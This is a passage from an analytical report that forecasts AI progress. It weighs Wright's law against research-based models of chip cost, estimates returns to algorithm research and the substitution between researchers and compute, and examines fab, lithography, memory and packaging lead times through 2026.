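A rival theory holds that technologies get cheaper mainly because companies gain experience in making them. Under Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 for aircraft, cost depends on cumulative production:

cost = constant × (cumulative production)^(−α)

*Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) defines the "learning rate" as the fraction by which cost falls with each doubling of cumulative production, or 1 − 2^(−α). If α is 0.32, the learning rate is 20%.

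Under Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. This is the same type of formula as the one linking FLOP per dollar to cumulative research. It is also hard to distinguish from a trend over time. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) points out that Wright's law and Moore's law can both be true. If cumulative production grows at a constant rate, a fixed percentage reduction in cost per doubling is also a fixed percentage reduction per year.

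*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) tested the two laws on a range of technologies. Wright's law had an advantage because its forecasts could use figures for future production, while the trend forecasts used only past costs. Even so, the errors of the two methods were highly correlated, so technologies that departed from one law tended to depart from the other.

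Chip research and chip sales have grown at similar rates. Worldwide sales rose by 6.8% a year from 2001 to 2024, according to the US chip industry's trade association (SIA, 2025), while research grew by 6.7% a year in Bloom and colleagues' baseline. The comparison is loose, because the periods differ and sales are measured in dollars rather than units produced. But with rates this similar, a forecaster could credit the progress to either research or sales and fit the past about equally well.

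Wright's law and Davidson's model make different predictions when production and research grow at different rates. Gartner (2026), a market research company, expects chip revenue to rise by 92% in 2026, from $809 billion to $1.6 trillion. If production grew at a similar rate and research didn't, Wright's law would predict faster progress than Davidson's model. However, revenue is a poor measure of production because it also rises when prices do, and memory chips account for more than half of the 2026 forecast.

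Engineers in a fab learn to reduce the share of defective chips as they process more wafers, but this experience can't produce a new chip design or a smaller transistor without research. Research probably accounts for most of the progress, but an r estimated from research alone probably includes some gains from production. If so, raising research budgets without making more chips would achieve less than an r of 5.2 implies.

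### FLOP per dollar since 2023

Davidson's 28% for GPUs came from an Epoch AI analysis of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, which found a doubling time of about 2.5 years. Progress since then has been faster. Epoch AI's newer data on chip sales show performance per dollar growing by 49% a year after inflation from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% range of 36% to 66%. Its dashboard still showed 49% in November 2026. That is a continuous rate of 40%, or a doubling every 1.7 years. If cumulative research grows at 5% a year, an r of 5.2 predicts only 26%. Matching the new rate would require either an r of 8 or cumulative research growth of 7.7% a year.

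Three years is a short time to detect a change in returns, and nearly all the improvement came in one step. Performance per dollar grew by 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Blackwell, Nvidia's new generation of chips. The trend also weights each chip by how much customers spent on it, whereas the older analysis counted every chip model equally.

A longer comparison gives some support to the higher rate. Nvidia's GB300, which customers began buying in volume in 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 but performs about 200 times as well. Performance per dollar therefore rose about 37-fold in nine years, which is also about 49% a year. These are only two chips, chosen from the top of Nvidia's range, but they make it less likely that the recent rate is due to Blackwell alone.

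Less precise arithmetic alone doesn't explain the faster growth. Epoch AI multiplies each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in the numbers it works with, so doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long doesn't count as an improvement. A developer who can train with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers gets that doubling on top of the 49%. The older GPU trend also excludes it, because it compares chips at 32 bits. Epoch AI found a similar trend for the 91 GPUs with 16-bit data, but neither trend includes the one-off jump from switching formats. Davidson's r therefore leaves out a gain that has been very large for AI.

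Nvidia's *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023) estimates what contributed to a thousandfold increase, over about ten years, in the speed at which a single chip runs trained models. The figures are per chip, not per dollar. Shorter number formats contributed a factor of about 16, since circuits for short numbers are smaller and more of them fit on a chip. New instructions that each do many operations at once contributed about 12.5. Nvidia's *Heeding Huang's Law* adds a factor of 2 from sparsity, a method that simplifies a model's weights so the chip has less arithmetic to do. The four generations of manufacturing process from 28 to 5 nanometres contributed only 2.5.

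On a logarithmic scale, the new processes account for about 13% of the gain and the number formats for 40%. Nvidia's breakdown probably understates manufacturing's contribution, because smaller transistors also made room for the circuits that produced the other gains. Still, most of the improvement came from changes in what chips calculate and how. Some of these changes can't continue for long. Going from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers took two halvings, and only three more are possible before a number is a single bit.

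Chip research budgets have probably grown too. Davidson put semiconductor research at about $70 billion a year when the industry's revenue was about $550 billion, or 13% of revenue. At that share, Gartner's revenue figures would imply about $100 billion of research in 2025 and $200 billion in 2026. The 2026 figure is almost certainly too high, because companies can't expand research teams as fast as revenue grows in a boom. Even if the yearly budget did double, cumulative research spending would take years to rise much, so the boom in sales is unlikely to explain why chips improved so quickly from 2023 to 2025.

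### Physical limits

With a constant r, the research formula lets FLOP per dollar improve forever. The Full Takeoff Model therefore reduces r towards zero as chips approach a physical limit, so each doubling is harder than the last by a growing factor. Davidson describes this as an extra conservative adjustment. He didn't investigate how much further current chip technology could improve.

*GATE* gets a similar result by multiplying the growth rate of hardware efficiency by a factor that falls from 1 to 0:

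log(maximum ÷ current level) ÷ log(maximum ÷ starting level)

Suppose the maximum is 200 times the starting level. Research that would improve chips by 40% a year at the start improves them by 20% a year once they are 14 times better, and by about 10% once they are 50 times better. Chips take about nine years to become 14 times better, compared with under seven without the limit.

The factor of 200 comes from Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*. CMOS is the transistor technology in nearly all of today's processors. They added up the energy that a fully optimised chip would have to use, including the energy lost in the wires between transistors. They estimated a maximum efficiency of about 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule, roughly 200 times that of processors at the time, and aimed to be accurate only to within a factor of ten.

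This limit applies to energy efficiency, so it only roughly indicates how much FLOP per dollar can still improve. Manufacturers could make equally efficient chips more cheaply, and a different technology could have a higher limit. A 200-fold improvement is between seven and eight doublings, which would take about 13 years at the recent pace. If cumulative research grew at 17% a year, which Davidson considers possible after a surge in investment, an r of 5.2 would imply the same improvement in six years. A forecast with fast-growing research budgets therefore depends heavily on where the limit lies, even if the historical estimate of r is right.

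## How quickly do returns to algorithm research diminish?

Estimates of r for algorithms are less reliable than those for chips, because both progress and research effort are harder to measure. Algorithmic efficiency has no price or physical size, so forecasters infer it from how well AI models do on tests. Much of the research happens inside companies that don't publish their staff numbers or methods. The data for most of modern AI also start only in about 2012.

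### Davidson's estimate

In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson measured progress with the image-recognition results that Cotra had used, whose 16-month halving time is a growth rate of 52% a year. For research input, he used a dissertation by Tamay Besiroglu, who had counted the researchers publishing papers in three branches of machine learning and weighted them by the average salary of scientists in their countries. Adjusted for inflation, input grew from 2012 to 2020 by 20% a year in computer vision, 36% in natural language processing and 42% in research on graphs, which are networks of linked data. Davidson divided the 52% by the 20% for computer vision and got an r of about 2.5.

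Davidson then halved it to 1.25, much as Cotra had slowed the trend itself, because a narrow benchmark may overstate progress towards general AI. Researchers may also tend to measure progress where it is fastest. He noted that the benchmark could instead understate progress, because some improvements save more computation in large training runs than in small ones.

Davidson's range for r ran from 0.8 to 5, and he found that a value of 2.5 would bring general AI forward by about three years. He expected research input to grow at 25% a year once investment surged, so that algorithmic efficiency would grow at 31%. Efficiency has actually grown at about 110% a year. With an r of 1.25, that would require research input to grow by 88% a year, which is close to what happened at the leading companies. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates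 that these companies' staff doubled or tripled each year between 2022 and 2025, a continuous rate of 69% to 110%. Davidson's main error may therefore have been to underestimate how fast research effort would grow. But company headcounts include people who aren't researchers, and many of the researchers had already been working on AI elsewhere, so effort in the whole field grew more slowly and the true r could be higher.

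### Results from five kinds of software

Erdil and colleagues compared better ways of estimating r than dividing one growth rate by another. Besides Stockfish, the chess program, they studied four fields:

- computer vision;
- reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, where they measured how few attempts it needs;
- SAT solvers, which look for a way to satisfy a long list of logical conditions;
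- linear programming, which finds the best plan under a set of limits, such as the cheapest delivery schedule.

For each of these four, they had only one figure for progress and a count of authors from OpenAlex, a database of publications. So they used Bayesian estimation, which starts with a broad range of possible values and gives more weight to those that would make the observed progress likely. They started by assuming a 90% probability that r was between 0.03 and 37.5.

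The data for the chess program Stockfish include 255 measurements of its playing strength. Faster hardware improves its play by a known amount, so its rating can be converted into efficiency, with a gain of about 99 rating points counting as a doubling. The exponents were then estimated by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the observed history most probable.

| Field and period | Time for efficiency to double | Ratio of growth rates | Estimated r | Uncertainty |
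|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | 2 years | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Stockfish, 2013–2024 | 15 months | 2.4 | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 |

The ranges in the first four rows are 90% intervals. Slow progress doesn't necessarily mean a low r. Linear programming improved about eight times more slowly than computer vision, but its research input also grew slowly, so the two values of r aren't far apart.

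The estimate of r for computer vision, 1.45, is well below Davidson's 2.5 for the same field. An efficiency that doubles every nine months grows by 92% a year, compared with his 52%, and an r of 1.45 implies that research input grew by 64% a year, compared with his 20%. Combining the faster efficiency growth with the slower input growth would give an r of 4.6, and the opposite combination would give 0.8. Reasonable choices about what to count in one field therefore produce nearly all of Davidson's range.

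For Stockfish, the ratio of growth rates is almost three times the fitted r of 0.83. Dividing growth rates works best when a technology has settled into steady growth, which Stockfish had not. Testing grew by 23% a year, which at the fitted r could sustain efficiency growth of only 19%, but efficiency grew by 55%. A young program can improve faster than its long-run rate while easy improvements are still available. Stockfish's developers also made a sudden large gain in 2020, when they added a small neural network to judge positions. The fitted model allows for such rare jumps, while the simple ratio treats them as part of the normal return to research. Language models are young too, so simple ratios may also overstate their r.

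### The identification problem

Taking logarithms of the law of motion shows why a record of steady growth reveals r but not λ or β:

log(growth rate of A) = log θ − β × log A + λ × log I

In steady growth, log A is r times log I plus a constant, so the last two terms always move together and a regression can't separate them. Erdil and colleagues' rule of thumb for less extreme cases is that the effective number of observations is the actual number times 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between log A and log I. At a correlation of 0.9, 100 observations are about as informative as 19 with no correlation.

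In their results for computer vision, for example, the upper end of the 90% range is 21 times the lower end for λ and 18 times for β, but only three times for r.

### Measuring efficiency in language models

Researchers can measure algorithmic efficiency by choosing a test and a passing score, as in the image-recognition study, and recording how little computation each new method needs to reach that score. The result is easy to interpret but covers only one task. They can also fit an equation to published results from many models, which gives an average over more tasks but depends on which equation they choose.

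*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) takes a third approach, using a family of models that one company trained with the same methods at different sizes. In Meta's first LLaMA family, a score that combines many benchmarks rose by 0.18 each time training computation increased 2.7-fold (a rise of 1 in its natural logarithm). Across the industry, the score achievable with a fixed amount of computation rose by 0.30 a year. A year of better algorithms therefore raised the score as much as multiplying computation by e^(0.30/0.18), or about 5 (95% interval 2 to 10). Using the LLaMA 2 family instead gives a factor of 4, with an interval from 1 (no progress) to 10.

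Other recent estimates also vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues cite threefold a year for pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text, and 3.5-fold or tenfold for the whole development process. In their example of a fixed target, the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell 700-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. In continuous rates, threefold is 110% and tenfold is 230%, so using tenfold instead of threefold roughly doubles r. Forecasters disagree partly because they have only uncertain estimates of how much computation went into models released since 2024.

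Efficiency gains may also depend on the size of the training run. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) define the gain as a function f(C), where a new method needs C/f(C) operations to match an old method that uses C. Suppose a new method halves the computation for a run of 10^20 FLOP but cuts it to an eighth for a run of 10^24 FLOP. A developer who scales up from the smaller run to the larger one will see the measured gain rise from 2 to 8, even though no one has discovered anything new.

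Scale seems to matter in practice. Cunningham and colleagues report the study's estimates of pretraining gains as 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the largest scales. These are continuous rates of 41% and 92%, so a forecaster who used the small-scale figure would get a value of r less than half as large. If developers stopped building larger training runs, researchers might produce gains closer to the lower rate. Evidence on how gains vary with scale is still thin, and the LLaMA comparison assumes that they are the same at every scale because there were too few data to test this.

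### Estimates of r since 2025

Davidson and Houlden, building on earlier work by Davidson and Daniel Eth, start from the estimate of 1.4 for computer vision. They double it to 2.8 because a developer can use a gain in efficiency to train a more capable system, and they raise it to 4 to include improvements that developers make after pretraining. They then reduce it to 3 because they are modelling a period in which computation for experiments stops growing. They cut it again to 1.7 because the scale of hardware would also be fixed, so researchers would lose the easy improvements they have been finding each time larger machines became available. They also expect returns to worsen as algorithms approach their limits, which brings the estimate for 2030 down to 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

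This is close to Davidson's old 1.25, but it measures something different. The output is how much useful research AI systems can do on a fixed amount of hardware, and only labour counts as input. The algorithmic efficiency term in the effective compute identity does not include the two upward adjustments. Without them, the corrections for computation and scale would reduce 1.4 to about 0.6. All the steps rest partly on judgement, and their errors multiply, so the agreement with the earlier figure is weak evidence for either figure.

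Another set of estimates, by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, has central values between 1.2 and 1.9 for three branches of AI research, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026).

Cunningham and colleagues propose measuring r directly from company accounts by dividing the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of all research inputs, each weighted by its share of spending. Companies haven't published enough to do this properly, but the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect allow a rough attempt. Salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. Each year, staff grew two- to threefold and the stock of AI chips grew 3.3-fold. If computation made up the other two-thirds of the cost and grew as fast as the chip stock, total research input grew at a continuously compounded rate of 103% to 116%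 a year. An annual efficiency gain of 3- to 3.5-fold then implies an r of 0.9 to 1.2, and a tenfold gain implies about 2. This calculation leaves out the computation that companies use to run AI systems as research assistants, for which there are no figures.

### Researchers or experiments?

In that calculation, most of the growth in research input comes from chips. Many of the older estimates count only authors, so they may attribute to authors gains that depended on larger experiments. Experiments use a lot of hardware. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, only 10% of OpenAI's research computation in 2024 went into final training runs. The largest dispute about algorithmic progress is whether hiring more researchers would speed it up much without more chips.

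Economists describe such cases with a function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

R = (a × L^s + (1 − a) × C^s)^(1/s), where s = 1 − 1/σ

R is research input, L is labour and C is computation for experiments, all measured relative to today, so each starts at 1. The weight a is labour's share. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), describes how easily one input can replace the other. If wages rise by 10% relative to the price of computation, a company that wants the same research at the lowest cost will increase computation per researcher by about 20% if σ is 2, but by only about 5% if σ is 0.5.

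The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. When σ is 1, the function becomes L^a × C^(1−a), the form that Davidson and Houlden use. When σ is zero, every researcher needs a fixed amount of computation, and the scarcer input alone determines R.

Suppose labour grows while computation stays fixed, and a is 0.5:

| σ | Research input with ten times the labour | With a hundred times the labour | Limit as labour grows |
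|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (substitutes) | 4.6 times | 35 times | None |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | None |
| 0.5 (complements) | 1.8 times | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| 0 | No change | No change | No change |

If labour and chips are substitutes, researchers can make up for scarce chips by designing experiments more carefully and running only the most promising. If they are complements, researchers soon have more ideas than they can test. In that case, a tenfold increase in labour achieves most of what an unlimited increase could, and the crowding exponent λ further reduces the effect on progress.

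### What companies' budgets suggest

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ from the choices of four companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek). Their data cover 2014 to 2024, with fewer years for the newer companies. If companies choose the cheapest mix of staff and computation, how that mix changes with relative prices shows how easily one can replace the other.

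Computation became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, and the companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on it. When buyers spend a larger share on something as it gets cheaper, they are usually substituting it for something else. From this pattern, Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which implies that researchers and computation are strong substitutes.

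Whitfill and Wu then considered that researchers may need experiments nearly as large as the company's biggest training runs. Those runs grew so fast that such experiments became more expensive, even though each operation became cheaper. The companies were therefore spending a growing share on experiments while the price of experiments rose, which suggests that they couldn't do without them. When Whitfill and Wu controlled for the size of training runs, they estimated σ at −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in their model, but zero is well within the margin of error and would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

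The same shift in budgets leads to opposite conclusions, depending on whether the useful unit is an operation or a large experiment. Whitfill and Wu lean towards the large experiment because, they argue, controlling for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the result if operations were the right unit. They changed their views only modestly, though, because both versions rest on poor data. They had total headcounts rather than numbers of researchers, took some wages from job advertisements, and assumed that every company always had the same ratio of research computation to training computation as OpenAI did in 2024.

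That last assumption especially undermines the estimate near zero. If research computation always grows in step with training runs, the number of large experiments a company can run never changes. With a σ of zero and experiments in short supply, research input wouldn't have grown at all, and algorithmic progress should have slowed as the easy ideas ran out. The measurements show no slowdown. Either smaller experiments are quite useful, or researchers have become better at predicting from them what will work at full size. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales, though it is unclear how far this will go as the largest models keep growing.

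A critic questioned the method's assumption that companies spend on each input according to what it contributes. The critic guessed that Anthropic would gain more from extra researchers than from extra chips, yet it spent more on chips. Companies may struggle to train new staff fast enough, or may buy chips for future products. Employees also receive much of their pay in shares, which have risen greatly in value. If these factors explain the spending, budgets reflect hiring and financing more than what each input contributes to research.

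### Dividing the credit

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tried to estimate how much of the gain in algorithms came from people and how much from hardware. He assumed that each year algorithmic efficiency improved about 3.5-fold, hardware grew fourfold and the workforce, adjusted for quality, doubled. He then used Davidson's λ of 0.7 to reduce the workforce growth to 1.6-fold.

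To weight the two inputs, Greenblatt guessed that research would be 2.5 times slower with a tenth of the computation. Since 10^0.4 is about 2.5, this gives computation an exponent of 0.4 and labour one of 0.6. The rest of the calculation follows a reader's correction, which Greenblatt accepted. Computation grew by a factor of 4 a year and labour by a factor of 1.6, so research input grew by 0.4 × log 4 + 0.6 × log 1.6, or 84% a year in continuous terms. About two-thirds of that growth came from hardware. Efficiency grew by 125% a year, and dividing this by 84% gives an r of 1.5 for both inputs together. If only labour grows, the return is 0.6 × 1.5, or 0.9.

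The answer depends heavily on the weight given to labour. AI researchers interviewed for *AI 2027*, a scenario of fast AI progress, thought that a tenth of the computation would make them only 40% slower, according to Davidson and Houlden. The share of salaries in development costs suggests a much lower weight than that answer does. The table keeps Greenblatt's growth figures and changes only the weights:

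| Basis for the weight | Labour's exponent | r for both inputs | Return to labour alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaries' share of costs | 0.33 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Assumption by Davidson and Houlden | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Greenblatt's guess | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Interviews for *AI 2027* | 0.78 | 1.9 | 1.4 |

The last column shows how many times efficiency doubles for each doubling of researchers' speed. It varies far more than r does, and it is the one that matters if labour becomes abundant while chips stay scarce, as could happen when AI systems do the research. If the number of researchers doubles instead of their speed, the return is only 0.7 times as large.

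Davidson replied that fourfold growth in hardware overstates the growth in useful experiments, because the largest models grew just as fast. If the number of useful experiments hadn't grown at all, all past progress would be due to labour, and the return to labour would be 2.7. He thought the true value was in between, since researchers may still learn something from an experiment the size of GPT-2. The calculation also assumes a σ of 1. If the inputs are complements, the return to labour would start near the value in the table and fall as chips became scarcer relative to researchers.

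### An experiment that would separate the views

The interviews and Greenblatt's guess each concern a single cut in computation, which isn't enough to estimate σ. If progress slows only a little after one cut, the reason might be that labour has a large weight or that it substitutes easily for computation. Comparing several cuts of different sizes could distinguish the two. When σ is 1, each successive halving of computation reduces research input by the same percentage. The percentage grows with each halving if labour and computation are complements (σ below 1) and shrinks if they are substitutes (σ above 1).

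A company could randomly assign similar research teams to receive all, half, a tenth or a hundredth of the usual computation. With equal weights, half the computation would leave research input at 73% if σ is 2.58, 71% if it is 1 and 67% if it is 0.5. These differences are too small to detect with a few teams. A tenth of the computation would leave research input at 46%, 32% and 18%, respectively. The trial would therefore need deep cuts, as well as some teams with extra researchers to test whether more people can make up for less computation.

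To find out whether researchers need large experiments or just a lot of total computation, the company could give other teams equal totals of computation but limit the size of each run. It would then have to train large models with each team's best methods, because an improvement that works at small scale may disappear at full size. The experiment would be expensive, and a few months might be too short for slower ideas to produce results. Records of how companies already divide chips among their teams would be cheaper to study, but managers tend to give more chips to promising projects, so the best-equipped teams would look more productive even if the chips made no difference.

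## How long does it take to add chip-making capacity?

Larger training runs and extra experiments both need more chips, and so more chip-making capacity. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that putting better machines into an existing fab would take about two years, while building a new leading-edge fab, one that can make the most advanced chips, would take four to five. These estimates run from when investors credibly commit to the project to some point between the first chips and full output.

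C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, gave slightly lower figures in the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). He said a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to ramp up to its planned output. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), he gave a figure of five to seven years, but that includes developing a new manufacturing process. A company can skip that step if it only wants more chips from a process it already has.

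### Site, building and cleanroom

A chipmaker first needs a site with plenty of electricity and water, and permission to build there. In the United States, getting permission can take years if the project needs a full federal environmental review. According to Epoch AI, these reviews took about 4.5 years on average between 2010 and 2018. But that average covers projects of every kind, and a fab on private land usually doesn't need a review unless it takes federal money. To avoid delays, companies can also apply for permits and buy land long before they commit to a fab. TSMC has already bought a second large plot in Arizona for this reason.

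Contractors then put up the shell (the foundations, frame and roof) and fit out the cleanroom, the production floor where filters keep dust away from the wafers because a single particle can ruin a chip. The cleanroom also needs pipes for chemicals, gases and very pure water. Contractors can finish one part of it while still building the next, but nobody can install machines in a part until it is clean.

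Fabs have taken longer to build in the United States than in Taiwan. In *No Permits, No Fabs* (2021), John VerWey of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology compared fabs of many kinds built between 1990 and 2020. American fabs took an average of 736 days from the start of construction to the start of production, and Taiwanese fabs took 654. The American average rose over that period, reaching about two and a half years by the 2010s.

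### Tools, test wafers and yield

A leading-edge fab contains hundreds of machines, called tools. Epoch AI puts the delivery time for the most important ones at 12 to 18 months. Delivery accounts for most of the two-year wait in an existing fab, but it may add no time in a new one, because the company can order tools during construction. If construction takes 24 months and delivery takes 18, a company that orders tools six months into construction can start installing them after 24 months, while one that orders after construction has to wait 42.

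Tools also account for most of the cost of a fab, so putting up a building early and leaving it empty is a fairly cheap way to save time. TSMC earlier budgeted $65 billion for three fabs in Arizona, or about $22 billion each, according to Focus Taiwan. In July 2026, it added $100 billion for at least four more plants there, some of them for packaging, which brought its total commitment to $265 billion. Epoch AI's estimates of lead times list $30 billion for upgrading a fab and $300 billion for a new one. These are the amounts that a single AI company would have to invest in computation before the supply of chips required such an upgrade or a new fab, not construction costs.

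Once tools are in place, engineers have to qualify them by running test wafers and adjusting the settings until the results meet the specification. They can start with the first tools while others are still arriving, but they can't test the whole process until every step has a working tool.

A wafer typically spends about three months in a leading-edge fab, passing through many hundreds of steps in a fixed order. A test of the full process therefore takes about three months, so engineers can run only about four successive rounds a year. They can test different changes on different wafers at the same time and rush a few wafers past the queue, but when one change depends on the results of another, they have to wait for the earlier test to finish.

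Engineers run these rounds mainly to raise the yield, the share of chips that work. If yield rises from 50% to 80%, the fab produces 60% more working chips from the same number of wafers. TSMC introduces each new process in Taiwan, close to its research teams, and fabs elsewhere can later use what the engineers in Taiwan have learned.

Even a successful production ramp takes several quarters to make much difference. TSMC began making 2-nanometre chips in volume in late 2025. These chips brought in 3% of its wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and 8% in the third, according to a Chinese report and transcript of TSMC's October earnings call (Zhang 2026, *台积电法说会*). TSMC expects its yearly capacity for them to more than double in 2027.

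Epoch AI estimates that companies sell an AI chip about 10 weeks after the fab finishes its wafer. In between, workers test the wafer, cut it up and package the chips together with their memory. The wafer also spends three months in the fab, so turning a blank wafer into an AI chip ready for sale takes over five months.

### TSMC in Arizona

TSMC's first two fabs in Arizona took, or will take, between four and five years from announcement to volume production, in line with Epoch AI's estimate:

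| | First fab | Second fab |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | May 2020 | December 2022 |
| Original date for production | 2024 | 2026 |
| First tools arrive | December 2022 | 2026 |
| Volume production | Late 2024 | Third quarter of 2027 (planned) |
| Total time | About 4.5 years | About 4.7 years |

For the first fab, the largest part of the wait came after most of the building was up. TSMC started construction in 2021 and took less than two years to bring in the first tools, then almost two more to reach volume production. In 2023 it postponed production to 2025, saying it couldn't find enough workers skilled enough to install the tools, though production started a little earlier than that.

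A fab's schedule also depends on how much the company wants the capacity, as the second fab shows. TSMC let the date slip from 2026 to 2028, then moved it up to the second half of 2027 after American customers pressed for more chips, as Focus Taiwan reported. By October 2026, workers were installing tools and TSMC had settled on the third quarter of 2027. The building had been complete since at least April 2026, so tool installation, qualification and the ramp will take at least 15 months.

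TSMC's latest schedule for Taiwan looks much faster. In October 2026, it announced an additional 3-nanometre fab in Tainan, where it already has a large cluster, with volume production planned for the first half of 2028. That is 15 to 20 months after the announcement, less than the two to three years that Wei says a building takes. TSMC had probably prepared the site or started building before it announced the fab. Announcement dates are therefore a poor guide to how fast companies build, and the gap between Arizona and Tainan exaggerates the difference between the two countries. Still, Tainan has contractors and engineers who have built many fabs, and the first Arizona project did not.

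### The wait for lithography machines

A chipmaker with a finished cleanroom may still have to wait for another company to build the lithography machines it needs. Leading-edge fabs use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines to project the finest patterns onto wafers, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. ASML also makes most immersion machines, an older type that prints the less detailed layers.

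Reports in 2026 that ASML planned to increase its capacity by about 30% in 2027 are correct. The figures in Morningstar's *ASML Earnings* work out at 29% to 31% a year for both types of machine:

| Machines per year | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 (possible) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard EUV | 65 | 85 | 110 |
| Immersion | 130 | 170 | 220 |

Standard EUV machines are the ones ASML calls Low-NA. A newer, more expensive type prints even finer patterns. ASML's production plan had grown during the year. In April, ASML (2026) expected to make at least 60 standard machines in 2026, and MarketBeat's *ASML Q1 2026 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) gives a figure of at least 80 for 2027.

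*ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) describes the further 30% increase for 2028 as only a possibility. By October, even that increase was not enough. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that planned supply would not fully meet demand in 2027 or 2028, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026). ASML was looking for ways to make more machines from 2028 onwards, and some customers already wanted to place orders for 2029 and 2030. A chipmaker that orders late may therefore wait much longer than the usual 12 to 18 months.

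ASML can grow this quickly because it is getting more out of its existing buildings. Webull's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) reports that the company didn't need new cleanroom space. In September, ASML began building a second large campus in Eindhoven, but the site was still under construction in late 2026 and is unlikely to add much output before 2028. ASML also depends on its suppliers, above all the German company Zeiss, which makes the mirrors for every EUV machine. If Zeiss has to expand its factories first, that could delay new fabs too.

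Lithography machines stay in use for many years, so a 30% rise in yearly shipments doesn't mean 30% more chips. If the world's fabs had 300 EUV machines, a year's shipments of 65 would increase the total by 22%, and shipments of 85 would increase it by 28%. Newer machines also process more wafers an hour, so capacity grows somewhat faster than the number of machines.

Forecasts of how many AI chips these machines can support depend heavily on that hourly rate. Dylan Patel, founder of the research company SemiAnalysis, argued in March 2026 that EUV machines would become the next bottleneck and would limit AI computation in 2030 to what 200 gigawatts of electricity can run. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, on a chip industry forum, user nl pointed out that Patel had assumed 75 wafers an hour, whereas ASML's specifications give 165 to 220. At those rates, the limit would be more than twice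 as high. Fabs may fall short of the specification for good reasons, such as longer exposures, so the size of the limit remains uncertain. The shortage itself isn't in much doubt. In July TSMC foresaw no bottlenecks to its expansion, but in October its finance chief described the supply of tools as tight.

### Memory and packaging

An AI chip needs a logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips right next to the logic die. It also needs advanced packaging to connect the two. TSMC does most of this packaging with a method called CoWoS.

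In 2025, the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies, according to Epoch AI, which concludes that packaging and memory were the main bottlenecks that year. AI companies had almost no other buyers to outbid for packaging and memory, but they could still take logic-die capacity from makers of phones and laptops. The 90% share of packaging and memory doesn't prove that there was a shortage, because suppliers make both mainly for AI chips and would sell them to the same few companies even in a glut.

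Packaging is the easiest of the three to expand. According to industry figures from Epoch AI, TSMC's CoWoS capacity grew nearly fivefold in two years, from 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that world output of 3- and 5-nanometre wafers rose only 2.3-fold over roughly the same period. Packaging is also cheaper. TSMC planned to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on new capacity in 2026, with only 10% to 20% going to packaging, testing and several smaller items combined.

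Epoch AI's sources expected 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026, while the market research firm TrendForce projected 120,000 to 130,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *A deeper look at the tightened chipmaking supply chain*. TrendForce's *AI Ignites Chip Arms Race for Advanced Capacity* (2026) reports that by April 2026, packaging orders were also going to other companies, namely SPIL, Amkor and Intel.

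Memory capacity is harder to add. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all HBM, in fabs that also produce ordinary memory. They can switch production to HBM fairly quickly, but a gigabyte of HBM takes three or four times as many wafers as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, according to an analyst interviewed by Tom's Hardware. If a company moves 10% of its wafers to HBM, its output of ordinary memory falls by 10%, and it gets only about a third of those gigabytes back as HBM. Switching therefore eases the HBM shortage but worsens the shortage of ordinary memory. Making more of both requires new fabs, which need the same cleanrooms and many of the same tools as logic fabs, including EUV machines, so memory makers are competing with TSMC for ASML's output. ASML (2026) expected its revenue from memory makers to rise by 75% in 2026.

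### What was scarcest in late 2026?

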